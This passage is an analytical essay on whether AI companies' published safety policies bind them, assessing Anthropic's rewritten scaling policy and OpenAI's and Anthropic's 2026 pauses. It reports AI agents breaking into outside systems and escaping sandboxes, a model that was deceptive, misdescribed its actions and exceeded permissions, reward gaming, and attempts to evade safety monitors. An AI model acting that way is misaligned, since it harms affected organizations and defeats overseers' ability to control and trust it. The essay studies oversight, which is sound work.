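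A judge would also find it harder to accept a signed form as proof of care after a catastrophe with many deaths than in a dispute over a promotion. Deference is more likely in smaller cases, or when the state is deciding whether to investigate a company that has not yet caused harm. Decisions about whether to investigate leave few public records, so they would be harder to study than court opinions.

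Courts and regulators could also defer to a company on what its framework means. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, the company and its critics read the same clause differently. A judge who accepted the company's reading because the company wrote the clause would let it decide after the event what it had promised.

Lawyers who want to prevent this can ask for specific evidence. The Justice Department asks which deals a compliance program stopped or changed. A court could usefully ask the same about releases, because a judge doesn't need to understand biology to follow the answer. In Northfield's case, the families' lawyer could ask who had the power to move the launch date and whether that person had seen the reviewers' report.

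Researchers could eventually test the prediction by coding AI rulings as Edelman and her colleagues coded employment opinions. California's reports will be less useful for this. From January 2027, the state must report annually on the safety incidents and employee reports it has reviewed, but in anonymized form, so readers won't learn which developer's framework it examined or what it found.

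## Should companies publish commitments they may not meet?

California can now penalize an AI developer that breaks its own framework, so a cautious developer may promise less. That would be a loss if ambitious promises do some good even when companies fail to keep them. Christensen, Morsing and Thyssen (2013) argued that such promises can do good in *CSR as Aspirational Talk*, a paper on corporate social responsibility (CSR). They used "aspirational talk" to mean public statements of what a company intends to become that don't match what it does now.

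### Whether talk leads to action or replaces it

In *The Organization of Hypocrisy* (1989), the Swedish organization theorist Nils Brunsson argued that organizations facing conflicting demands can satisfy some people by what they say and others by what they do. On this account, a promise can make action less likely, because the people who wanted the action feel that they have won and stop asking for it. This goes further than Meyer and Rowan's view that policy and practice diverge. If Brunsson is right, an AI developer might find it easier to build dangerous models quickly after publishing a strict policy on pausing.

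Christensen and his colleagues build on the idea of organizational hypocrisy but reach a more hopeful conclusion. They treat speech as a form of action. When a company announces an ambition, its staff and customers can quote the announcement back to it. An engineer who wants money for safety work can point to the chief executive's speech, and a campaigner can ask why the company hasn't done what it described. The gap between words and deeds may then be a stage the company passes through as it improves.

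The two accounts differ mostly over how the audience will respond to a promise. Brunsson is probably right if people relax once they hear it, but Christensen and colleagues may be right if people keep asking whether the company has kept it.

The management scholars Peter Fleming and Subhabrata Bobby Banerjee argued in *When Performativity Fails* (2016) that researchers had put too much faith in the power of words to change companies. Words have such effects only under the right conditions. A judge's sentence changes someone's life because courts and prisons enforce it, but there may be nothing to enforce a manager's announced commitment to human rights.

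### What banks and federal contractors did

Under the Equator Principles, a voluntary standard, banks assess the environmental and social risks of large projects they finance, such as dams and pipelines. *Talking the Talk, Moral Entrapment, Creeping Commitment* (Haack, Schoeneborn and Wickert, 2012) studies the stories that banks and their observers told about the standard as it moved from formal adoption to wider acceptance. The title describes a process in which banks start by talking, find it morally awkward to back out, and gradually become more committed.

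Campaigners used the banks' words against them. When the banks drafted a third edition of the principles, a coordinator at the campaign group BankTrack accused them of claiming to follow the "gold standard" while financing tar sands, coal plants and Arctic drilling. This supports the idea that public statements give critics something to hold a company to. But at least in the critics' view, years of such statements had not stopped the banks from financing the projects that mattered most. A study of stories can't show whether the banks financed fewer harmful projects than they would have otherwise.

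The evidence on American employers is firmer. Federal contractors had to set goals for employing women and minorities as part of their affirmative action plans. In *What Promises Are Worth*, Leonard used government records to study these goals. He found that contractors set inflated goals and did not meet them as strictly as one would expect of quotas, but those that promised to employ more women and minorities did employ more of them in later years.

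A promise can indicate what a firm will do without influencing it, since a firm that already meant to hire more women would probably set a higher goal. Leonard thought the goals also affected hiring, because they seemed to have prompted extra hiring at workplaces that the government reviewed. The review process as a whole worked, though the individual sanctions appeared to have little effect. That fits Short and Toffel's finding that companies keep their promises better under steady surveillance than under an explicit threat.

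Publishing a commitment that a company may not fully meet can still help if the company can meet it in part. If Northfield, a hypothetical developer, promises to hire 40 safety testers and hires 12, it may still have more testers than it would have had without the promise. A promise to stop work on a dangerous model is different, because if Northfield continues the work, it hasn't kept any part of the promise. Outsiders can also learn how much to trust a company's hiring goals by watching it miss them every year, but the first test of a promise to pause might be the only one that matters.

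### When ambitious talk helps

*Vicious and Virtuous Circles of Aspirational Talk* (2020) describes how aspirational talk can backfire inside a company. Managers persuade themselves with their own words, while staff start to compare those words with what they see at work. If managers keep repeating the message, staff become disengaged. To avoid this, managers have to let people argue openly about the gap between words and practice. The article is conceptual, so it doesn't measure how often this happens.

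People who work in corporate responsibility tend to be more positive about public statements, though they have reason to be, since making them is part of their job. Lisa Koep interviewed professionals in the UK, Ireland and the United States, and one executive called public statements a "commitment device", according to Emerald Publishing.

Together, these studies suggest that the defense of aspirational talk holds under three conditions. Somebody has to be able to use the company's words against it, as government reviewers could with the contractors' goals. The company has to admit when it falls short, or its staff will conclude that nobody meant what they said. It also must not quietly lower the goal to match its performance. If the contractors had cut each year's goal to the previous year's result, they would have had a perfect record, but the government would have learned nothing from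 the goals.

### What Anthropic promised and what it promises now

Anthropic's original promise not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards was more than an aspiration, because it set a condition and specified what the company would do. When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, it kept a promise to delay its work in only two situations, both involving models that could dramatically speed up AI research:

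- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that the risk is under control, but only while it believes it has a significant lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has the risk under control. It will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

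Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies. In the current edition, Anthropic adds that it "would strongly consider" a pause in other cases, but outsiders could not show that it had failed to consider one.

The rest of the old promise is now a recommendation to the whole industry. Anthropic says it will try not to make the goals on its own roadmap less ambitious simply because it can't achieve them. Each Risk Report must cover any goals that Anthropic changed or missed.

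### The case that Anthropic corrected a mistake

In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, argues that the old policy had done some good but was starting to do harm.

The benefits came largely from people inside the company invoking its public commitments, much as Christensen and colleagues would expect. Anthropic wanted filters that would stop users from tricking its models into helping with chemical or biological weapons. Building them took work from many departments with different priorities, and the filters sometimes annoyed customers by blocking harmless requests. The Responsible Scaling Officer coordinated the work in regular meetings with the departments, and everyone knew that the company had declared the goal publicly. Karnofsky believes Anthropic would not have achieved such strong filters without something very similar to the policy, though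 he isn't sure they were worth all the effort.

Anthropic later published a report on these safeguards. When someone proposed loosening one, colleagues often pointed out that the company would have to explain the change in its next update. The report did not prevent such changes, but people had to think about how they would defend them.

The next set of safeguards was much harder to achieve. Readers generally understood the old policy to require protection against government-backed thieves, and Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of needing it within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to achieve this in time without pausing, perhaps for years, or restricting the models so tightly that the effect would be similar. This led to the pressure he described to find that models fell below the threshold. GovAI also lists that pressure among the justifications for the rewrite.

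Karnofsky also doubts that a pause by one company would persuade anyone. In May 2025 Anthropic adopted stronger safeguards because it could no longer make a good case that the risk of weapons misuse was low. More than nine months later, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He thinks a company that paused while the evidence was this unclear would look alarmist and encourage its competitors.

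On this reading, Anthropic found a flaw in its first attempt, explained it publicly, and replaced a promise it couldn't keep with achievable goals. Karnofsky concedes that Anthropic was responsible for many people's impression that it was committed to a unilateral pause.

### The case that the promise never bound

Many critics don't accept that this was an ordinary revision. In a LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one person recalled Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Another objection there was that a pause had always depended on whether Anthropic's leaders thought it was a good idea, because they could rewrite the policy if they didn't.

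The timing gives the critics some support, because Anthropic dropped its original promise before anyone could see whether it would keep it. Karnofsky began pushing for the change in February 2025. That May, Anthropic issued an edition of its policy that still opened with the promise. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic announced that its latest model had not reached a threshold for automating AI research, but that this was becoming hard to rule out with confidence. Two weeks later it replaced the policy. Reaching that threshold would only have required a written case about the model's risks, so Anthropic wasn't escaping an immediate duty to pause.

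METR's 2023 proposal for such policies suggested a more demanding exception. As Karnofsky quotes it, a company could continue in some scenarios if less careful competitors were moving ahead, but it had to tell its employees, its board and the government that it was using the exception and that its work was no longer safe. Anthropic made no such admission when it rewrote its policy.

Karnofsky answers that he doesn't believe the risk from today's models is high, and that using the exception wouldn't have caused much alarm anyway. The first point is fair, since a company shouldn't announce a danger it doesn't think exists. The second is weaker, because having to make an embarrassing announcement might also make a company think harder before going ahead.

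Karnofsky knows the policy as well as anyone, but he isn't neutral. He works for Anthropic and led the rewrite, and one LessWrong commenter pointed out that his family stands to profit when the company goes public.

Karnofsky's account of the filters is reasonable evidence that the policy changed how Anthropic's staff spent their time, so in that respect it was binding. There is no good evidence that it ever stopped a model, and Karnofsky doesn't believe any leading developer would pause for long because of such a policy. The promise therefore seems to have made Anthropic work harder on safeguards without committing it to stop if they weren't ready.

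Companies can also pause without having promised to, as Anthropic and OpenAI did with some of their work in the summer of 2026. In November, Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its safety and security. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, said no incident had prompted the delay. This is some evidence that a more flexible policy doesn't lead to inaction. But Anthropic chose when to stop and for how long, and it could probably have gone ahead without breaking any promise.

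### How the new goals are working

Anthropic has so far kept its old goals public. In February 2026, it set a goal of building an internal method by January 2027 for getting past its chemical and biological weapons filters. The method had to work at least as well as the combined efforts of the outsiders it rewards for trying. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) preserves the original wording and reports that the company met the goal on October 6, after a comparison using its biological weapons filters. Readers can therefore see that the goal also covered chemical weapons and ask how Anthropic tested that part. But the company assessed its own result, and meeting a goal early doesn't show how it would handle missing one.

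Anthropic's changes to its threshold for automated AI research are harder to judge. The threshold affects when outside review becomes compulsory and when the remaining promises to delay can apply, and the company revised it in April and again in July 2026. Under the July wording, a model would not cross the threshold if AI was greatly speeding up research but other factors were slowing it down, so that overall progress stayed level. Anthropic didn't hide the change, since it explained it in its policy and included a section on it in its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August. It may well be right that the idea is hard to define. But it has an interest in a narrow definition, so outsiders should check whether later revisions keep making the threshold harder to reach.

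In July, Anthropic also limited who receives its full Risk Report. All employees with regular clearance used to receive it. Now the company need only give it to 200 employees, and the others with regular clearance receive a version with minimal redactions. The change is sensible because some details are too sensitive to share widely in a growing company. But Anthropic relies on employees who have read the full report to object if the public version leaves out too much, and fewer of them can now do so.

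### Who bears the cost of a withdrawn promise

Some people in the LessWrong discussion said that others had relied on the old promise, even in career decisions. Karnofsky replied that this was probably partly true, but that he had seen few specific examples of who had promised what to whom. Asking for examples is reasonable, but people who took a job partly because of the promise may not want to say so publicly.

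Legislators may also have lost something, although there is no evidence that any voted differently because of these commitments. In 2023, Karnofsky hoped that regulators would treat companies' voluntary policies as a minimum if there was the political will. Under SB 53, a developer that weakens its framework may also reduce what the law requires of it.

Anthropic addresses SB 53's requirements in a separate document. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reports that the policy advocate Nathan Calvin criticized that document for having no binding provisions on models the company uses internally. Amodei answered Calvin's broader criticisms by listing things Anthropic had done, including supporting SB 53 and delaying a model called Mythos. A record of costly actions is better evidence of good intentions than a promise, but a legislator can't tell from it what the company will do next time.

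Karnofsky thinks regulators could conclude from the rewrite that companies aren't committed to the safety measures they recommend, or that companies can't keep the risk low without regulation. He thinks both are mostly true. The second conclusion would help the case for stronger laws, but Anthropic may have made itself a less persuasive advocate for the standards it recommends. One LessWrong commenter compared this to preaching veganism without being a vegan.

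### Making promises harder to withdraw

If critics attack every company that falls short of what it said, other companies will learn to say less. A company that meets seven of its ten goals shouldn't look worse than one that set none. Karnofsky writes that he would have pushed for a far less ambitious first policy if he had expected people to see any loosening as dishonorable. *Timely hypocrisy* (Christensen, Morsing and Thyssen, 2019) observes that people may now treat all sorts of inconsistencies as hypocrisy.

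A company gains trust and attracts staff as soon as it makes a safety promise. If it can later withdraw the promise without consequences, careless companies will make the same promises as careful ones, and outsiders won't be able to tell them apart. Westphal and Zajac's research on symbolic measures suggests that empty promises can also deter real reforms.

Outsiders could be lenient when a company openly misses a goal, and much less lenient when it hides the failure or changes the goal afterward. A promise to stop in certain circumstances needs more protection, because others may make plans that depend on it. At Anthropic, the board approves changes to the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and a new version can take effect the day the company publishes it, as the February rewrite did.

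Anthropic could instead agree to give six months' notice and obtain the trust's consent before weakening any promise to delay. It could still correct a mistake, but employees and legislators would have time to respond before the old promise lapsed.

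## A worked assessment of OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their AI models had broken into other organizations' computers during tests of the models' hacking ability. Both companies then stopped some of their own work, and in September OpenAI called off the release of a new model. The companies gave something up in making these decisions, so the decisions are better evidence that safety procedures bind than a policy document is. But if a company would have paused anyway, the pause doesn't show that its safety procedure was binding.

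### The warning OpenAI did not act on

OpenAI had an AI Safety Incident Response Plan before the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI admits in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that an internal team noticed in late May that an agent was using an unauthorized message board and accessing the internet without permission. The leaders who handled a security incident on July 5 didn't realize what this meant. Their teams fixed the problems they knew about, the tests resumed, and on July 11 the agents got into Hugging Face's systems. On July 20, four days after Hugging Face made the break-in public, OpenAI connected it to its own tests. Axios reports in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs.

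Some people at OpenAI had the information, and others had the power to stop the tests. Northfield, the invented developer, had the same problem when its launch committee never saw the reviewers' report. OpenAI is now writing clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it. The text of the old plan as it stood in May would show whether it was too unclear on these points to bind anyone when it was most needed, or whether it was clear and staff didn't follow it.

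OpenAI also had software that checks models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it didn't run on these tests. The company estimates that the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is useful evidence because OpenAI could compare the new procedure with a record of what happened. The estimate may be too favorable, since OpenAI had by then improved its monitoring with hindsight, and it doesn't show whether the security team would have acted on the alert.

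### The August pauses

OpenAI first responded with an emergency halt to its most advanced models' work on research computers wherever they could run code or use tools with internet access. It then decided job by job what could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and held back its largest planned run for longer. It announced the training pause on August 18 in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

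The incident response plan may have covered the emergency stop, but OpenAI cites no written rule that required the two-week pause. It writes that the new risks call for an approach beyond its current Preparedness Framework. It doesn't name the person or committee that decided on the pause. It mentions "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gives no total. Its only figure is that monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing power used by the work being monitored. Fortune (2026) reported that other research and work on customer products continued.

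OpenAI would almost certainly have stopped the affected work even without a framework. Its models had broken into another company and gained control of part of OpenAI's own research network, and most companies would shut down the machines involved until they understood the problem. It is harder to say whether, without the framework, OpenAI would have paused training for two weeks or kept the largest run on hold until August 28.

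The framework had a clearer effect on Astra, a model that had played no part in the breach. On August 7, OpenAI determined that Astra might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. The company already required monitoring when its other leading models used tools in reinforcement learning or tests, and it extended this to every use of Astra with tools. The breach alone can't explain why Astra had stricter rules than the other models that month. But OpenAI introduced this monitoring after the breach, and the same classification might have led to a much weaker response if the breach hadn't happened.

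### The release of GPT-6 Astra

A Critical rating obliges OpenAI to halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. On September 1, four days after restarting its largest training run, the company announced in a single post that Astra had reached the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were good enough for release. Outsiders therefore never saw a period when Astra was officially Critical and OpenAI was waiting for adequate safeguards. OpenAI had spent much of August strengthening its controls, so it may have done nothing wrong, but a company that announces both conclusions together will always appear to have followed the rule.

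OpenAI writes that it delayed parts of Astra's development and release, but it gives no original release date, so readers can't tell how long the delay was. The post also doesn't mention the Safety Advisory Group. The group may have recommended release, or the company's leaders may have overruled it.

OpenAI is more specific about the model. Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. In a simulation based on the July tests, Sol tried to get into systems outside its task 56 percent of the time when it ran without its usual safeguards, while Astra never did. The results are encouraging, but OpenAI ran the tests itself and didn't say what score would have stopped the release.

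Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported the release on September 3. OpenAI planned to let only a small group of testers use the model for advanced cybersecurity work at first, and it warned customers that the new checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate tasks. The framework probably contributed to these restrictions, because it requires safeguards against misuse. But OpenAI's agents had been in the news for hacking, so the company would also have had good commercial reasons to restrict a model that was better at it.

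### A second pause and a shelved model

In September an OpenAI research model gained limited internet access that it wasn't supposed to have, and the company paused training of its most capable models. Training resumed on October 1, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems and fixed the previously unknown flaws they found. The pause probably made those systems safer.

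OpenAI announced the restart on October 23. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company had by then told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents. METR and Redwood Research, another outside research group, had also reported several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI told them it had patched all the ones that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups hadn't verified the fixes.

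Since August, OpenAI had expected staff to pause any activity that set off the most severe kind of alert, unless they could confirm within 30 minutes that the alert was false. That rule could explain stopping one run. Pausing all the company's most capable models went much further, and news reports mention no rule that required it.

On September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. The model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). In internal tests, it was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes described its actions inaccurately (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). It also tended to do more than it had permission to do. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it had done worse than the previous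 version in two safety evaluations, but The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* notes that the original report didn't identify them.

OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence from either company that a safety test stopped a release. OpenAI gave reasons specific to this model, and it had launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna the week before. If it had only been worried about publicity, it would have had reason to hold those back too. Astra would probably have come out in October if its results had been better, so the tests seem to have been binding. But OpenAI hasn't published the passing score or said who made the decision.

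Outside pressure may still have affected how strict a safety standard OpenAI applied. It made the announcement during its second training pause and a day before its developer conference, while researchers and government officials were calling for stronger oversight. Scrapping this model was also easier because more were due soon, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*. The same test results might not have stopped a release the year before. It would therefore be useful to see what OpenAI does if a model gets similar results when there is less outside pressure.

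### What outside investigators could examine at OpenAI

Two METR employees and Redwood's chief scientist spent six days at OpenAI investigating the July breach and took no payment. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes their terms. OpenAI gave them more than a thousand complete records of what its agents had done, but it could redact anything that wasn't already public.

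Their report was 91 pages long, compared with 37 for OpenAI's own, according to Fortune (2026). But OpenAI had asked them to look only at July 7 to 13. The earlier incidents in training, the company's own investigation and its planned remedies were outside their scope, and they didn't see OpenAI's report before publication. They could therefore explain a great deal about how the models behaved, but not why staff hadn't escalated the warning in May or whether the pause was long enough.

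METR has since called for fuller investigations. The Decoder reports that investigators would need to run the models themselves, read complete records, interview staff and search the training data. To judge procedures, they would also need to see the messages between the people who noticed a problem and those who could stop the work.

### What Anthropic had already done before July

On July 30 Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems in three incidents. An outside company's test environment had been connected to the internet by mistake. Anthropic began looking for such cases only after OpenAI's disclosure, so its own procedures hadn't caught them. On August 4 the British government's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had also taken unauthorized actions online during one of the institute's tests.

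News reports grouped several of Anthropic's measures as a response to the incidents, but some of the most demanding ones began before the incidents. In early April the company's security team began a company-wide effort to strengthen its defenses. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and how product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its usual work, and most had done so by early summer.

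Also in April, Anthropic froze changes to its reinforcement learning environments for about a month. These are the tasks a model practices on, and some of them rewarded cheating. Staff flagged more than 10 percent of the environments in use, and each one needed a fix and a new certificate before it could be used for training again. In February, the company had thrown away three days of training on a model called Mythos Preview because the model was learning to game its rewards.

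Neither the July incidents nor the press coverage that followed could have caused any of this. A rule that keeps a faulty environment out of training until somebody fixes it is binding, at least when staff apply it. Anthropic admits that its staff sometimes didn't, because reviewers dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

It is less clear that the company's published policy deserves the credit. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* includes public security goals and says that many of its goals require departments to work together, as they did in April. But Anthropic attributes the effort to its security team's judgment that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defenses. The company also had an obvious interest in better security because its models had become more attractive to thieves. It would probably have spent heavily on security even without a safety framework, though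 perhaps not so quickly.

The effort also missed the area where things went wrong, even though Anthropic put many people to work on security. Anthropic writes that it had overlooked evaluations, particularly those run by outsiders. For these it relied largely on one layer of protection, the setup of the test environment, and it usually reviewed only a sample of the records afterwards.

### Anthropic's pauses

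After the incidents, Anthropic stopped outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models and briefly stopped its own. It resumed the outside tests after asking the testers to follow new practices, such as verifying before each test that the environment is sealed. It also paused training in its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. By August 31 most of this training had resumed, but some environments still needed a manual review or better monitoring.

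Anthropic doesn't say who ordered these pauses, or that its Responsible Scaling Policy required any of them. It gives no figure for their cost, but they didn't stop it from building new models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the company finished training runs for three unreleased models in July, August to September, and September to October.

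Some of this would have happened without a written procedure, as at OpenAI. A company that has just learned that its models broke into real systems during outside tests has good reason to suspend those tests. The pause in training is stronger evidence of caution, because the incidents had happened during evaluations and Anthropic could have fixed only the evaluations.

Anthropic also tested whether faulty environments were dangerous by training a model on 80 of them. In simulations, the model attacked other systems and tried to get around safety monitoring. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, didn't behave as badly. This is fairly direct evidence that keeping such environments out of training reduces a real risk. But the evidence comes from simulations that Anthropic designed, and models trained with its protections had still caused the July incidents.

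### Other explanations for the pauses

Both companies had reasons to look careful. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, notes that both were reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations of around a trillion dollars. Investors would dislike another breach, but they would also dislike seeing the company fall behind a competitor. Short, partial pauses with detailed public explanations are about what we would expect from companies trying to avoid both. The share sales explain Anthropic's work in April less well, because it didn't describe that work in full until August.

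Staff pressure is another possible explanation for the pauses. More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed a letter asking the American government to help build a way to slow AI development if necessary. Some people in the industry thought the letter had directly caused the pauses. The letter can't explain OpenAI's emergency stop, which began immediately after the breach, but it may have encouraged both companies to pause for longer or to announce what they had done. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist, so staff pressure is hard to separate from the leaders' own views.

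Publicity probably mattered more at OpenAI. Hugging Face had already revealed the break-in, so OpenAI had little chance of keeping its part secret. Anthropic found and disclosed its own incidents, though by then it would have looked much worse if somebody else had found them first.

Steven Adler, the former OpenAI researcher, welcomed the pauses but told Nolan that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of "ad hoc decisions to slow down". His criticism fits the evidence, since most of the pauses followed an embarrassing event and neither company had published a rule that would have let outsiders predict when a pause would start or end.

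### From October to December

Anthropic's relations with METR show both the value and the limits of outside review. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) appeared with its conclusions unredacted, although Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review. In November, METR agreed in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

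Readers can't easily check who was right. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a related study of how much AI is speeding up the company's research, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder whom NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* identifies as the Responsible Scaling Officer, defended the redactions, arguing that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he also promised a report on where Anthropic stands against its own policy.

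Later in November, Anthropic decided to delay its next model. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, which makes it a better test of the company's policy than the summer pauses. But METR had just reported that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, and the company was planning to go public that month, so it is again unclear whether the policy caused the delay.

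OpenAI's next release should be easier to judge than Astra if staff carry out the stage-by-stage safety reviews the company promised in November and keep the records. OpenAI's outside assessors were due to start work in early December.

### The completed assessment

In the table, "shown" means specific public evidence supports a favorable answer. A company's own account counts if it is detailed enough for staff or reviewers to contradict. "Partly shown" means the evidence covers only some of the decisions or leaves out something important. "Not shown" means the public evidence doesn't support a favorable answer, though private records might.

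| Question | OpenAI | Anthropic | Missing document that could change the mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did a published commitment require the decisions? | Partly shown. The Critical threshold led to stricter rules for Astra, but no known clause required the pauses. | Not shown. Anthropic ties none of its pauses to its policy. | OpenAI: the passing scores for GPT-6.1 Astra, dated before the tests. Anthropic: the rule behind its August pauses. |
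| Was one person or office responsible? | Not shown. OpenAI names nobody for the pauses and was still clarifying who could stop a run. | Partly shown. It has a named officer, but his part in the pauses is unknown. | OpenAI: the advisory group's recommendations and the leaders' replies. Anthropic: the officer's approvals and objections. |
| Were the reviewers independent? | Partly shown. They took no payment, but OpenAI limited their scope. | Partly shown. METR disagreed with the company in public, but much of its evidence is secret. | OpenAI: an outside review of how managers handled the May warning. Anthropic: the review of the July incidents that it has asked METR to do. |
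| Were there resources and consequences? | Partly shown. Monitoring is expensive, but nothing is known about consequences for missing the warning. | Shown. About 150 engineers changed jobs, and faulty environments stayed out of training. | OpenAI: safety staffing and computing power before and after July. Anthropic: the exit criteria for its security work, which might prove weak. |
| Could outsiders see what happened? | Shown for the breach, which two detailed reports cover. Not shown for the decisions. | Partly shown. Its account is frank, but outsiders have confirmed little of it. | OpenAI: minutes of the release decisions. Anthropic: complete records of the July incidents for an outside reviewer. |
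| Did the paperwork address the danger more than the blame? | Partly shown. OpenAI admits that it missed warnings, but kept its remedies out of the outside review. | Partly shown. It admits errors by reviewers, but stresses that its internal security did not contribute. | Both: the safety teams' original advice, to compare with the published version. |
| Did the procedures reduce the risk? | Partly shown. Testing during the second pause found flaws, but outsiders have not verified the fixes they asked for. | Partly shown. Its experiment supports removing faulty environments. | Both: an outside team's repeat of the company's main tests. |
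| Have courts or regulators looked behind the paperwork? | Not shown. No ruling has tested its procedures. | Not shown, for the same reason. | Both: a ruling or enforcement decision that examines whether a review could have stopped a release. |
| Did the company report openly on its own commitments? | Not shown. A model reached Critical before OpenAI published the new framework it had expected to have by then. | Partly shown. It reports on its roadmap, but had still to deliver McCandlish's report in early November. | OpenAI: the new framework, with reasons for each change. Anthropic: the report McCandlish promised. |

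Many of these documents probably exist already, and the companies wouldn't have to publish all of them. METR's staff at Anthropic could ask to see the officer's approvals and objections. OpenAI's assessors could do the same only if the company first extended their work to cover whether it follows its own rules.
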